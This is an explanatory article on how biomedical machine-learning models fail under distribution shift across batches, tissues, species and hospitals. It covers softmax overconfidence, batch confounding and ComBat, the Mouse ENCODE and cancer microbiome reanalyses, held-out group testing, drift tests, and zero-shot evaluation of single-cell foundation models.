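# Using biomedical machine learning on unfamiliar data: failures across batches, tissues, species and hospitals, and when a model should decline to answer

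## What changes when a biomedical model meets new data

Biomedical machine learning fits statistical models to measurements from cells, tissue or patients to predict something that is slow or expensive to determine by hand, such as a cell's type or a patient's risk of sepsis. The data a model learns from are its source data. Most users apply the model to data from a different laboratory, tissue, species or hospital, called the target data. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, whether in the inputs, in how often each label occurs, or in the relation between inputs and labels. A model that performs very well on its source data can perform badly after such a shift, and its stated confidence often does not reflect the decline.

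Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *scSuperAnnotator*, tested ten programs for cell annotation, the task of assigning a cell-type label to a cell from its measured gene expression. They took a labelled human pancreas dataset, deleted every alpha cell (the type that secretes the hormone glucagon), and gave the programs the rest as source data. They then ran the programs on pancreas data from other laboratories that still included alpha cells, 886 of them in one dataset. The only defensible output for these cells was no label. Five of the ten programs rarely left a cell unlabelled, and gave most alpha cells the label of another pancreatic cell type.

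One of the five, ACTINN, is a neural network. Its input for an alpha cell is a list of numbers, one per gene, recording how much RNA from that gene the instrument counted. Layers of weights, set during training, combine these numbers into one score for each known cell type, such as beta, delta or ductal. The program then converts the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable type. It has no score for "alpha", because the source data had no alpha cells, and no score for "something else".

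Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of out-of-distribution detection methods for data shifts in single-cell transcriptomics*, write the general form of such a classifier as a function from an input $x$ to $K$ probabilities, where $K$ is the number of known types:

$$f(x) = (p_1, \dots, p_K), \qquad 0 \le p_k \le 1, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k = 1.$$

The model's class probabilities sum to one whether the input is a beta cell, an alpha cell, two cells stuck together in a droplet, or a list of random numbers.

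### Why a high probability does not mean a familiar input

The usual last step is the softmax function, which turns scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a model classifies cells as beta, delta or acinar, and an ordinary beta cell gets scores of 9, 4 and 3. Softmax converts these scores into a 0.991 probability that the cell is beta. An alpha cell, which fits none of the three types, gets −1, −6 and −7. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, which are the same for both cells, so the alpha cell also gets a 0.991 probability of being beta. Its low scores might have revealed that it fit none of the types, but softmax discards that information.

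A model's top probability can even rise as inputs move further from the source data. In a linear model, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If a cell's scores are 2, 1 and 0, its top probability is 0.67. Tripling every input changes the scores to 6, 3 and 0 and raises the top probability to 0.95. Multiplying the original inputs by five raises it to 0.993, even though the resulting input may lie far outside the source data.

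Training also pushes the network toward larger scores. The standard training penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. In the example, it falls from 0.41 to 0.05 when the scores triple, even though the network had already labeled the cell correctly. Training therefore keeps inflating the scores of cells that the network already classifies correctly. Theunissen and colleagues relay this explanation of why deep networks tend to be overconfident.

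A silent failure is a wrong output that neither the model's confidence nor any other check flags. Christidis, Ghazi and colleagues (2026) describe in *scDiagnostics* how this happens in cell annotation. When a cell's state is missing from the source data, the program labels the cell as the most similar type available, and standard workflows often fail to catch the mistake.

Methods that don't use softmax can produce the same result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A single-cell atlas and Shiny-based framework for murine lung injury and remodeling*, labelled cells from injured mouse lungs with SingleR, a program that picks the known type whose gene expression correlates best with the cell's, using two atlases of healthy lung as source data. SingleR labelled eosinophils, white blood cells that had moved in during the inflammation, as neutrophils. It also labelled most macrophages newly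 formed from blood monocytes as the kinds of macrophage that live in healthy lung. These mistakes are hard to catch because they are plausible. Anyone reading the output would see familiar cell types and miss the cells that the injury had brought in.

### What the model receives, and what alters it

RNA sequencing measures gene activity by counting the RNA copied from each gene. Bulk sequencing, the older form, produces one list of counts for a whole piece of tissue, with about 20,000 numbers for the human protein-coding genes. Single-cell sequencing produces a list for every cell. Most of the counts in these lists are zero because the chemistry captures only part of the RNA in a cell.

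A batch is a set of samples that a laboratory processes together, with the same equipment, reagents, protocol, operator or date. A batch effect is a difference between batches caused by the processing rather than by biology. For single-cell data, Qi and colleagues list causes including the share of RNA captured, the number of reads per cell and stray background RNA. Batches can also differ because some protocols count each molecule once, while others read whole transcripts, which favours long genes. Wang and colleagues recovered few epithelial cells from their lung samples and suspect that the enzyme they used to loosen the tissue was too mild.

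A new tissue changes gene expression itself and introduces new cell types. A new species does both, and researchers must also match genes across species, such as mouse and human, before one model can use data from both. Some genes have no match. Even within a species, cell types don't always match. In the data used in *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types*, 72% of the cell types in one lemur's data were absent from another's.

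The size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's predictions. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* found a larger shift between RNA sequencing and microarrays, an older way to measure gene activity, than between cell lines and patients' leukaemia samples from another laboratory. Cell annotation, however, relies on a fairly small set of marker genes. Theunissen and colleagues point out that a new protocol can change thousands of measurements and leave the markers usable, while a new tissue may change the data less overall but disrupt those genes.

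A stained tissue slide reaches the model as an image. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, dyes it (most often so that cell nuclei turn blue-purple and the rest pink) and scans it. Software then divides the scan into small tiles of red, green and blue pixel values. Dye strength, slice thickness and the scanner's colour response vary by batch. A new tissue or species changes the shapes and arrangement of the cells. Each hospital has its own staining routine and scanner, so a change of hospital is usually also a change of batch.

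A hospital record is a table of ages, diagnosis codes, drugs and laboratory values with their times. Its many gaps carry information, because a missing blood test means that no doctor ordered it. Tissue and species are not relevant here, but a new analyser or coding system acts like a new batch. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) notes that the typical range of many entries can differ between hospitals.

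An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the source data contained few or no examples of its kind. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava) separates semantic OOD inputs, which belong to no known class, from covariate OOD inputs, which belong to a known class but look unfamiliar. For example, an alpha cell is a semantic OOD input for a model that has no alpha-cell label, while a familiar tumour with an unusual stain is a covariate one. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* recommends specifying what was held out in every evaluation, since success with a new donor is weak evidence of success with data from a new laboratory or measuring platform.

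### Three kinds of shift, in symbols

The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ describes how often each input $x$ occurs with each label $y$. It can be factored in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and each kind of shift changes one factor in a product while the other stays the same.

| Kind | Changes | Stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | population drift |
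| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | prior probability shift, prevalence shift |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | concept drift |

The names for types of shift vary between papers, so readers have to check the symbols in each one. For example, *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" to mean a change in $p(y \mid x)$.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a model may be moved to a hospital with older patients, where a patient with given values has the same risk as at the original hospital. The model may still misjudge the older patients' risk, because its training data included few of them.

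Label shift fits cases in which the label causes the input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the textbook example of diseases causing symptoms, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses a pandemic. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a pattern of symptoms appears in 80% of infected people and 10% of others. If 10% of patients are infected, a patient with the pattern has the infection with probability $0.08/(0.08+0.09) = 0.47$. If 40% are infected, the probability is $0.32/(0.32+0.06) = 0.84$. The disease causes the same symptoms in both cases, but a model that still assumes 10% prevalence will give an estimate that is far too low. A cell type missing from the source data is the extreme case, because $p(y)=0$ in the source and $p(y)>0$ in the target, and reweighting the known labels cannot correct for it.

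In concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. The same survey of medical imaging gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Unlabelled data can be enough to detect a change in $p(x)$. In the pandemic example, the share of patients with the symptom pattern rises from 17% to 38%, which can be measured without any diagnoses. Concept shift in the strict sense cannot be detected this way, because $p(x)$ stays the same. A footnote in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example in which a yes-or-no task keeps its inputs but has its labels reversed, so that the new $q(y \mid x)$ equals $1 - p(y \mid x)$. Every quantity that depends on $x$ alone keeps its distribution, including the averages, the distances to the source data and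 all of the model's outputs. A model that was right on 90% of cases is now right on 10%, with the same confidence in each answer.

A similar problem occurs in genomics, where some models predict how active a stretch of DNA is from its sequence. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, note that the same stretch can have different effects in different cell types. If a model trained on liver labels is applied to neurons from the same person, its inputs are practically identical to the old ones, so a check on the inputs finds nothing wrong. Only new labels from the neurons can show the problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learning method for much the same reason.

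Theunissen and colleagues leave concept shift out of their work on cell annotation because, they argue, it does not arise there naturally. That is fair as long as everyone draws the borders between cell types in the same place, but this is a strong assumption. Laboratories do not even use the same labels. López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*, had to harmonise the labels of their lung datasets before they could compare them. Different kinds of shift also occur together in real data. A new hospital may have both older patients and a different treatment policy, and people may then notice the change in $p(x)$ but miss the one in $p(y \mid x)$.

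### AUROC and calibration

Studies of distribution shift often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If three sick patients score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.7 and 0.3, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six sick–healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is also used to evaluate detectors of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs, which are then the positive cases.

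AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, although a cut-off of 0.5 would then classify nobody as sick. This matters under label shift, as in an example from *CaSTLe*, the paper behind another of the five programs that relabelled the alpha cells. The example uses two mouse-retina datasets. Rods, the receptors for dim light, made up 0.3% of the source cells and 65.6% of the target cells. The rod classifier reached an AUROC of 0.886 on the target, but its accuracy was 65.2%, slightly worse than calling every cell a rod.

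A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right 7 times out of 10 when its confidence is 0.7 (Engelmann, Hetzel and colleagues, 2022, *Uncertainty Quantification for Atlas-Level Cell Type Transfer*). If a model labels 100 cells with 0.9 confidence and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 0.3. If it labels another 100 with 0.7 confidence and gets 70 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of cases, which is 0.15 here.

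A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives every patient a 10% risk in a population where 10% are sick, it has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration also depends on the population. In the pandemic example, the probability of 0.47 was right at the old infection rate but wrong at the new one. Calibration is also an average, so it can hide errors concentrated in one group. If 1,000 cells each get a probability of 0.95 and 950 of the labels are right, calibration is perfect, even if the 50 errors include every cell of a type that the source data lacked.

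### The order of work

The first step in applying a model to a new dataset is to check the source data for confounding, where batch and label vary together. If they do, the model may have learned to recognise the batch, which can be tested on whole batches kept out of training. Published results from other tissues, species and hospitals then give an idea of how far accuracy tends to fall. The next step is to add a detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and an uncertainty estimate, a number meant to rise when a prediction is more likely to be wrong. Someone has to choose the value at which the model declines to answer, and may also replace single labels with prediction sets, which are lists of labels with a stated error rate. The declined cases still need a diagnosis or a label, so a hospital has to find the staff and time for them before it starts using the model.

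## Checking for batch confounding and testing on whole held-out batches

Before anyone trains a model, or trusts one, a simple table can show whether its source data are confounded. Each row is a batch and each column is a label. Each entry counts the donors or patients with that label in that batch, not their cells or image tiles. The worst possible table looks like this, for an invented study of one gene in humans and mice:

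| | Human samples | Mouse samples |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Batch 2 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the gene averages 7 units in the human samples and 4 in the mouse samples. The difference is the species effect $s$ plus the batch effect $b$:

$$s + b = 3.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The species may differ by 3 with no batch effect, the batches may differ by 3 with no species effect, or $s$ may be 5 and $b$ may be −2. All of these fit the data perfectly, so no correction method can determine which is correct. A thousand more samples in the same layout would only make the estimate of 3 more precise. Correcting for batch anyway makes the two averages equal, which removes the whole difference whether or not it was real.

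A third batch containing both species would solve the problem. If the human samples exceed the mouse samples by 1 unit in that batch, then $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, provided that processing shifts both species by the same amount.

In most real datasets, batch and diagnosis are only partly confounded. Suppose batch A has 45 sick and 5 healthy patients, and batch B has 5 sick and 45 healthy. Someone who knew only each patient's batch could guess the diagnosis correctly 90% of the time. A model with 90% accuracy on these patients may therefore have learned nothing about the disease. It is worth calculating how accurately diagnosis can be guessed from each recorded processing variable alone, including date, plate, operator, scanner and hospital.

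### What ComBat does to the data

When labels overlap across batches, a correction has something to work with. One of the most common in genomics is ComBat. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* gives its model for the value of gene $g$ in sample $j$ of batch $i$:

$$Y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + X_{ij}\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

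Here $\alpha_g$ is the gene's overall level, and $X_{ij}\beta_g$ is the effect of known conditions such as disease or tissue. The batch shifts the gene's measured level by $\gamma_{ig}$ (location) and multiplies its random variation $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ by $\delta_{ig}$ (scale). Statisticians call this a location-and-scale model.

The correction has three steps, which *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* sets out for brain scans. ComBat first subtracts the gene's overall level and condition effect and divides by its standard deviation $\hat\sigma_g$, which gives a standardised value $Z_{ijg}$. It then estimates each batch's shift and stretch. A batch of four samples gives a noisy estimate for any single gene, so ComBat pulls that estimate toward the typical value for all genes in the batch. Finally it removes the batch terms and puts the rest back:

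$$Y^{\text{ComBat}}_{ijg} = \frac{\hat\sigma_g}{\hat\delta^*_{ig}}\left(Z_{ijg} - \hat\gamma^*_{ig}\right) + \hat\alpha_g + X_{ij}\hat\beta_g.$$

For example, if a gene has an overall level of 8, a disease effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a sick patient's reading of 11 becomes $Z = 2$. If the batch has a shift of 1.5 and a stretch of 2, the corrected reading is $(2 - 1.5)/2 + 8 + 1 = 9.25$.

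ComBat works best in a balanced design, where each label makes up the same share of every batch. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* that, in such a design, correcting additive batch effects does not change the estimated difference between groups. The correction still makes a real difference easier to detect because it removes noise.

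Batch correction can remove real biological differences when the design is unbalanced. Suppose batch 1 has nine sick patients and one healthy one, and batch 2 has the reverse. A gene reads 10 in every sick patient and 0 in every healthy one, and there is no batch effect. The batch averages are 9 and 1. The simplest correction subtracts each batch's average from its samples, which leaves the sick patients averaging 1.8 and the healthy ones −1.8, a difference of 3.6 instead of the true 10.

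Giving ComBat the labels, through the $X_{ij}\beta_g$ term, protects the difference but creates another problem. The estimate of the batch effect now depends heavily on the lone healthy patient in batch 1 and the lone sick patient in batch 2. Any error in it moves most of the sick patients one way and most of the healthy ones the other, which looks like an effect of disease. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, quantify this by comparing two effective sample sizes. With $n_{iA}$ and $n_{iB}$ patients from groups A and B in batch $i$, and totals $n_A$ and $n_B$, they are

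$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}, \qquad \nu_0 = \frac{1}{1/n_A + 1/n_B}.$$

In the example, the data support a $\nu$ of only 1.8, but a later test that ignores batches assumes $\nu_0$, which is 5. In a large study with the same proportions, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 24%. Recruiting more patients in the same proportions doesn't help, because the ratio of $\nu$ to $\nu_0$ stays the same.

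Nygaard and colleagues found the same problem in published data comparing Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, with a generic version. Several batches contained only one of the two drugs. When they ran ComBat with the treatment labels and then an ordinary statistical test, 2,011 genes appeared to differ. When they instead included batch in the test itself, 11 did. They also replaced the measurements with random numbers, kept the batch layout, and ran the same analysis. Anyone can repeat this check on their own pipeline, and any differences it finds in the random numbers are false positives. Li and colleagues add that real differences can instead lose significance when batches differ strongly in spread.

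The version of ComBat that preserves differences between label groups requires the labels of the samples it corrects. The model is supposed to predict those labels for target data, so using this version on a test set leaks the answers into the model's inputs.

### The Mouse ENCODE reanalysis

In 2014 the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a project to map the working parts of the mouse genome, reported that gene activity in humans and mice groups more by species than by tissue. A mouse liver would tend to resemble other mouse organs more than it resembled a human liver. Most earlier studies had found the opposite, and the result cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human disease. The main evidence was RNA sequencing of 13 tissues from each species, all processed by one laboratory using one protocol.

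Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used the raw files to work out which samples had been sequenced together. The name of every read (a short stretch of sequence) in these files includes the machine, run, flowcell and lane. Of the five batches, two contained only human samples, two contained only mouse samples, and one contained both. The design was therefore close to the unsolvable table above, with a single mixed batch to connect the species.

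They first reproduced the grouping by species. Then they dropped weakly expressed and mitochondrial genes, normalised the counts, and ran the batch-correction method ComBat with terms for batch, species and tissue. The samples now grouped mostly by tissue. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which samples vary most. The first five components together held 56% of the variation and none of them separated the species, but the sixth, which held 6%, did. Only the batch correction reversed the original grouping, and their other choices made little difference.

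The reversal does not prove that tissue matters more, because Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledged that their correction also removed most of the species effect. They called the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong", since the design could not answer the question. They also admitted that they found grouping by tissue more intuitive and would have accepted most reasonable analyses that produced it.

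The result of the correction also depends on whether the counts are normalised first. Tran, Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), in *A graph-based algorithm for RNA-seq data normalization*, ran ComBat on the same 26 samples. After correction, the samples grouped mostly by species when the counts were raw and mostly by tissue when they had been normalised.

Other experiments gave better evidence. Hardison (2016), in *A guide to translation of research results from model organisms to human*, describes a meta-analysis of four studies, including the disputed one, that found strong grouping by tissue. But not every gene follows this pattern. In a study of six organs from seven species, 1,245 of 6,283 genes varied mainly by tissue, 268 varied mainly by species, and 2,661 varied little at all. Hardison recommends more caution in applying mouse results to humans for the genes that vary by species, and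 the same caution makes sense for a model that depends on those genes.

### The cancer microbiome dispute

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues looked for microbes in 33 types of cancer, using data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of sequenced tumours. They took the reads that did not match the human genome and assigned them to bacteria, viruses and other microbes. They then trained classifiers to distinguish each cancer from the rest, and most were 95% to 100% accurate. The study raised the prospect of a blood test for cancer and was key to the founding of the start-up Micronoma.

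In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and described two errors. The first was that human reads were misclassified as bacterial. Many draft bacterial genomes contain stray human sequence, and the database that Poore and colleagues searched did not include the human genome, so human reads were matched to bacterial genomes instead. Poore and colleagues had reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample in bladder cancer, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

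The second error was in the normalisation. The archive's samples came from several sequencing centres, so Poore and colleagues had used a method called Voom-SNM to remove differences between batches. Gihawi and colleagues found that the method had given some cancers distinctive values for microbes that nobody had detected in them. One was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. All 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had zero reads of it. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the thousands of other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore find most of these cancers by looking for low values of this virus.

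Gihawi and colleagues could not tell exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point to the study design, in which ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina's sequencing centre. Suppose a correction subtracts 0.2 from every value from one centre and 0.5 from every value from another. A count of zero becomes −0.2 or −0.5, which identifies the centre, and the centre narrows down the cancer type. This can happen even if the correction doesn't use the cancer type.

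To measure the effect, Gihawi and colleagues selected microbes and samples for which every raw count was zero. They then trained a classifier for each of 32 cancers on the corresponding normalised values, using 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours. The median classifier identified 94% of the tumours of its own type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 did at least as well as the original classifiers.

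The original team responded in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that their normalisation had not used cancer-type labels. They also trained separate classifiers on raw and normalised data within each of seven sequencing centres, and found that the two versions had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar microbes. The team attributed the inflated read counts to the older human reference genome in use at the time, and still found differences between cancers after removing human reads much more strictly.

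The comparison within centres is the best part of this defence, because a tag for the centre cannot distinguish cancer types when every sample comes from the same centre. But it does not rule out confounding by batches within a centre. Sepich-Poore and colleagues conceded that cancer types were unevenly distributed across both sequencing centres and the hospitals that supplied the tissue. They accepted that the correction could in theory have introduced information about cancer type, but considered the practical effect minimal.

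Austin and Korem, who co-wrote the 2024 response, later challenged the reasoning about zeros in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025). They used the centred log-ratio, which divides each microbe's share of a sample by the geometric mean of all the shares and takes the logarithm. It uses neither labels nor other samples, so it cannot leak information from them. Since zero has no logarithm, they first added 0.000001 to every share. In their simulation, the geometric mean was typically 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other. A microbe absent from every sample therefore got values of about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second, which separated the groups perfectly. The same transformation produced differences linked to cancer in three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had used as examples.

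Austin and Korem are right that values linked to a label, in a column that began as all zeros, do not prove leakage. But they say their work does not validate the original study, and it does not address the human reads. Writing for the critics in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) said that he did not object to the theory, but that it was directed against a claim the critics had not made.

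By then *Nature* had retracted the 2020 paper with the agreement of all its authors. Experts had reviewed both the criticism and the response. According to the June 2024 notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the problems affected some of the results, and the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported. More than a dozen other studies had reused the data, including one that predicted cancer prognosis and drug response. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted that study too, after they reanalysed their data with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce their results (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

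Some tumours do contain microbes. Dohlman, Mjelle, Wood and colleagues searched 16,369 tumour genomes from a British project (*Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, 2026). In most cancer types the microbial signal was indistinguishable from background, but tumours of the mouth and digestive tract contained communities of microbes. This is a much narrower finding than a distinctive microbial signature for nearly every cancer.

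### Testing on whole held-out groups

Testing on a random share of the samples cannot expose an artificial tag like the one for *Hepandensovirus*, because the tag is in both the training and test samples. Random splits are even more misleading when each person contributes many cells or image tiles. If ten donors, five of them with a disease, each contribute 1,000 cells, a random 80/20 split puts about 800 cells from every donor in the training set and 200 in the test set. Each cell reflects its donor's inherited gene variants and the quirks of its batch, so the model can learn to recognise each donor and predict that donor's diagnosis. It might score 98% on the random split and 60% on cells from two new donors. Neighbouring tiles from a tissue slide can show parts of the same gland in the same dye, and pathology models can also pick up signs of the hospital that made the slide.

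The remedy is to split the data by group instead of by row. Every cell or tile gets the identifier of its group, and each group goes entirely into training or entirely into testing. The choice of group depends on what will be new when the model is used.

| Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospital | All data from some patients |
| New runs in the same laboratory | Whole batches |
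| A new hospital | Whole hospitals |
| A new tissue | Every sample of that tissue |
| A new species | Every sample from that species |

If a model will be used on data that differs from its training data in several ways at once, the test data should differ in all of those ways too. For example, if a model will be used on a new tissue, kidney, from new donors, a test on kidney cells is too easy when the training data includes liver cells from the same donors.

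With few groups, the usual procedure is to leave out one at a time. For five hospitals, this means training five models, each on four hospitals, and testing each on the hospital left out. Every step that learns from data, including normalisation, gene selection, batch correction and tuning, has to use only the four training hospitals. Running batch correction on all five hospitals first would give the model information about the test hospital that it might not have in practice. If the correction will use unlabelled target data in practice, it should also be given the test hospital's unlabelled data, but not its labels.

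Researchers should calculate accuracy separately for each group, because pooling can hide confounding. Suppose hospital A has 80 sick and 20 healthy patients, and hospital B has 10 sick and 90 healthy. A model that gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low score has an AUROC of 0.85 on the pooled patients, but 0.5 within each hospital, which is no better than chance.

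Holding out whole batches cannot fix a fully confounded design. If all the sick patients are in one batch, leaving it out removes every example of the disease from training. The only solution is to collect data in which sick and healthy patients share batches.

### Why the number of groups is the sample size

A test on 5,000 patients from five hospitals is large as a test of those hospitals but small as a test of hospitals in general. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between hospitals, $G$ the number of hospitals, $n$ the number of patients in each, and $a$ the average accuracy. The standard error of the average is roughly

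$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{G} + \frac{a(1-a)}{Gn}}.$$

Suppose a model is tested at five hospitals with 1,000 patients each. Its average accuracy is 80%, and accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard error of the average accuracy is then 3.6 points. Treating the 5,000 patients as independent gives 0.6 points, which is far too small. Testing ten times as many patients at each hospital would barely change the 3.6, but testing at ten hospitals instead of five would reduce it to 2.6.

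The uncertainty about any one new hospital is larger still. With five hospitals, a 95% prediction interval for the sixth runs from about 56% to the maximum of 100%, even though the average looks quite precise. The calculation is approximate because models trained on overlapping sets of hospitals are not independent. A test on a single outside hospital gives no estimate of $\tau$. Authors should therefore publish the result for every group, so readers can see the worst one.

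The same reasoning applies to donors, batches and species. A million cells from four donors provide only four observations of how the model handles a new donor.

### Comparing source and target data without labels

Someone with a new dataset usually has no labels for it yet, but can still check whether its inputs resemble the source data. One way is to train a classifier to predict which dataset each sample came from. The user marks source samples 0 and target samples 1, trains on some donors from each dataset, and tests on the others. An AUROC closer to 1 means the classifier can tell the datasets apart more easily. The features it relies on often point to the cause of the difference, such as a few genes that one protocol misses.

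A high AUROC for telling the new dataset apart from the source data needs to be compared with the AUROCs for telling the source laboratories apart from one another. A value of 0.97 is less worrying if several source laboratories are just as easy to tell apart and the model held up when each of these was left out in turn. If the source laboratories reach only 0.6, the new dataset is outside the range the tests covered.

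The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. For every value $t$, it takes the share of source samples at or below $t$, written $F_S(t)$, and the same share for the target, $F_T(t)$. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_t \left| F_S(t) - F_T(t) \right|.$$

If 40% of source cells and 65% of target cells have at most two counts of a gene, $D$ is at least 0.25. With 100 independent samples in each dataset, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level, but with 100,000 in each, a gap of 0.006 is enough, which is too small to matter for most purposes. Cells from one donor are not independent, so the test overstates the significance of a gap. With 20,000 genes, about 1,000 would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if nothing had changed, so the user has to correct for the number of tests.

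Testing features separately can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose two genes are either both on or both off in every cell of the source data, while exactly one of them is on in each cell of the target data. If each gene is on in half of the cells in both datasets, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no difference for either gene.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features together. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that gives 1 for two identical samples and falls toward 0 as they move apart. It then compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity between them:

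$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are source samples and $y$ and $y'$ are target samples. Coding on as 1 and off as 0, and using the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$ for two cells at distance $d$, the two-gene example gives an average similarity of 0.68 within each dataset and 0.61 between them. The result is 0.15, where identical datasets would give 0. To judge whether a value could be chance, the user shuffles whole donors between the datasets many times and counts how often the shuffled value is as large. The answer depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance. With thousands of genes almost every pair of cells is far apart, so users often compress the data first.

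None of these three checks measures accuracy. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on younger patients and 60% accurate on older ones. If the share of older patients is 30 percentage points higher at a new hospital, accuracy falls by 10.5 points. If the model were 95% accurate on both groups, the same shift would not change its accuracy, yet the checks would give the same results in both cases. A new cell type that makes up 1% of the sample can cause serious errors while barely affecting any of the checks, and they do not detect concept shift at all.

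A significant difference is therefore a reason to label some of the target data. If the model is right on 80% of 200 randomly chosen patients from a new hospital, its accuracy there is known to within about 5.5 percentage points.

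## How accuracy changes across tissues, laboratories and species in genomics

Labelling a sample of the new data takes time, but users can learn beforehand from published tests which transfers tend to fail. Many recent tests in single-cell genomics concern foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data so that other people can reuse their internal representations for many tasks. The representation of one cell is a list of numbers called an embedding. Ideally, beta cells from different laboratories have similar embeddings that differ from those of alpha cells.

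Geneformer and scGPT are two widely used single-cell models. Geneformer takes a cell's genes in order of expression and predicts which genes belong at hidden positions in the list. scGPT sorts expression levels into 50 bins and predicts the hidden bins. Researchers often fine-tune these models by training them further on labelled cells. A laboratory exploring an unfamiliar tissue has no labels, so it has to use the model's embeddings without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot use.

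### Single-cell foundation models without retraining

Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested both models this way on five datasets and compared them with three methods that need less computation. The simplest keeps the 2,000 genes whose expression varies most and uses no model. Harmony moves cells from different batches toward each other, and scVI is a smaller neural network that the user fits to each dataset. None of the three needs cell-type labels.

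The first test was whether cells of the same type lie close together. Overall, both foundation models did worse than all three methods that need less computing power. scGPT came first on only one dataset, which contained about 12,000 blood cells.

The second test was whether cells from different batches mix. On pancreas data from five sources, both models could merge experiments that used the same technique but generally failed to merge those that used different ones. On every dataset, batch explained a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data, so the model had made the batch effect worse. scGPT did better on two datasets that also mixed donors, but its pretraining data had included both datasets.

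Kedzierska and colleagues considered two explanations. Filling in hidden genes might be a poor way to learn embeddings, or the models might not have learned to fill them in. The evidence for the second explanation is fairly strong. Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted roughly the average bin whatever the true value, and its error was larger than that from always predicting the mean. With the embedding, it did only slightly better than that baseline. Geneformer's predicted gene rankings had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true rankings.

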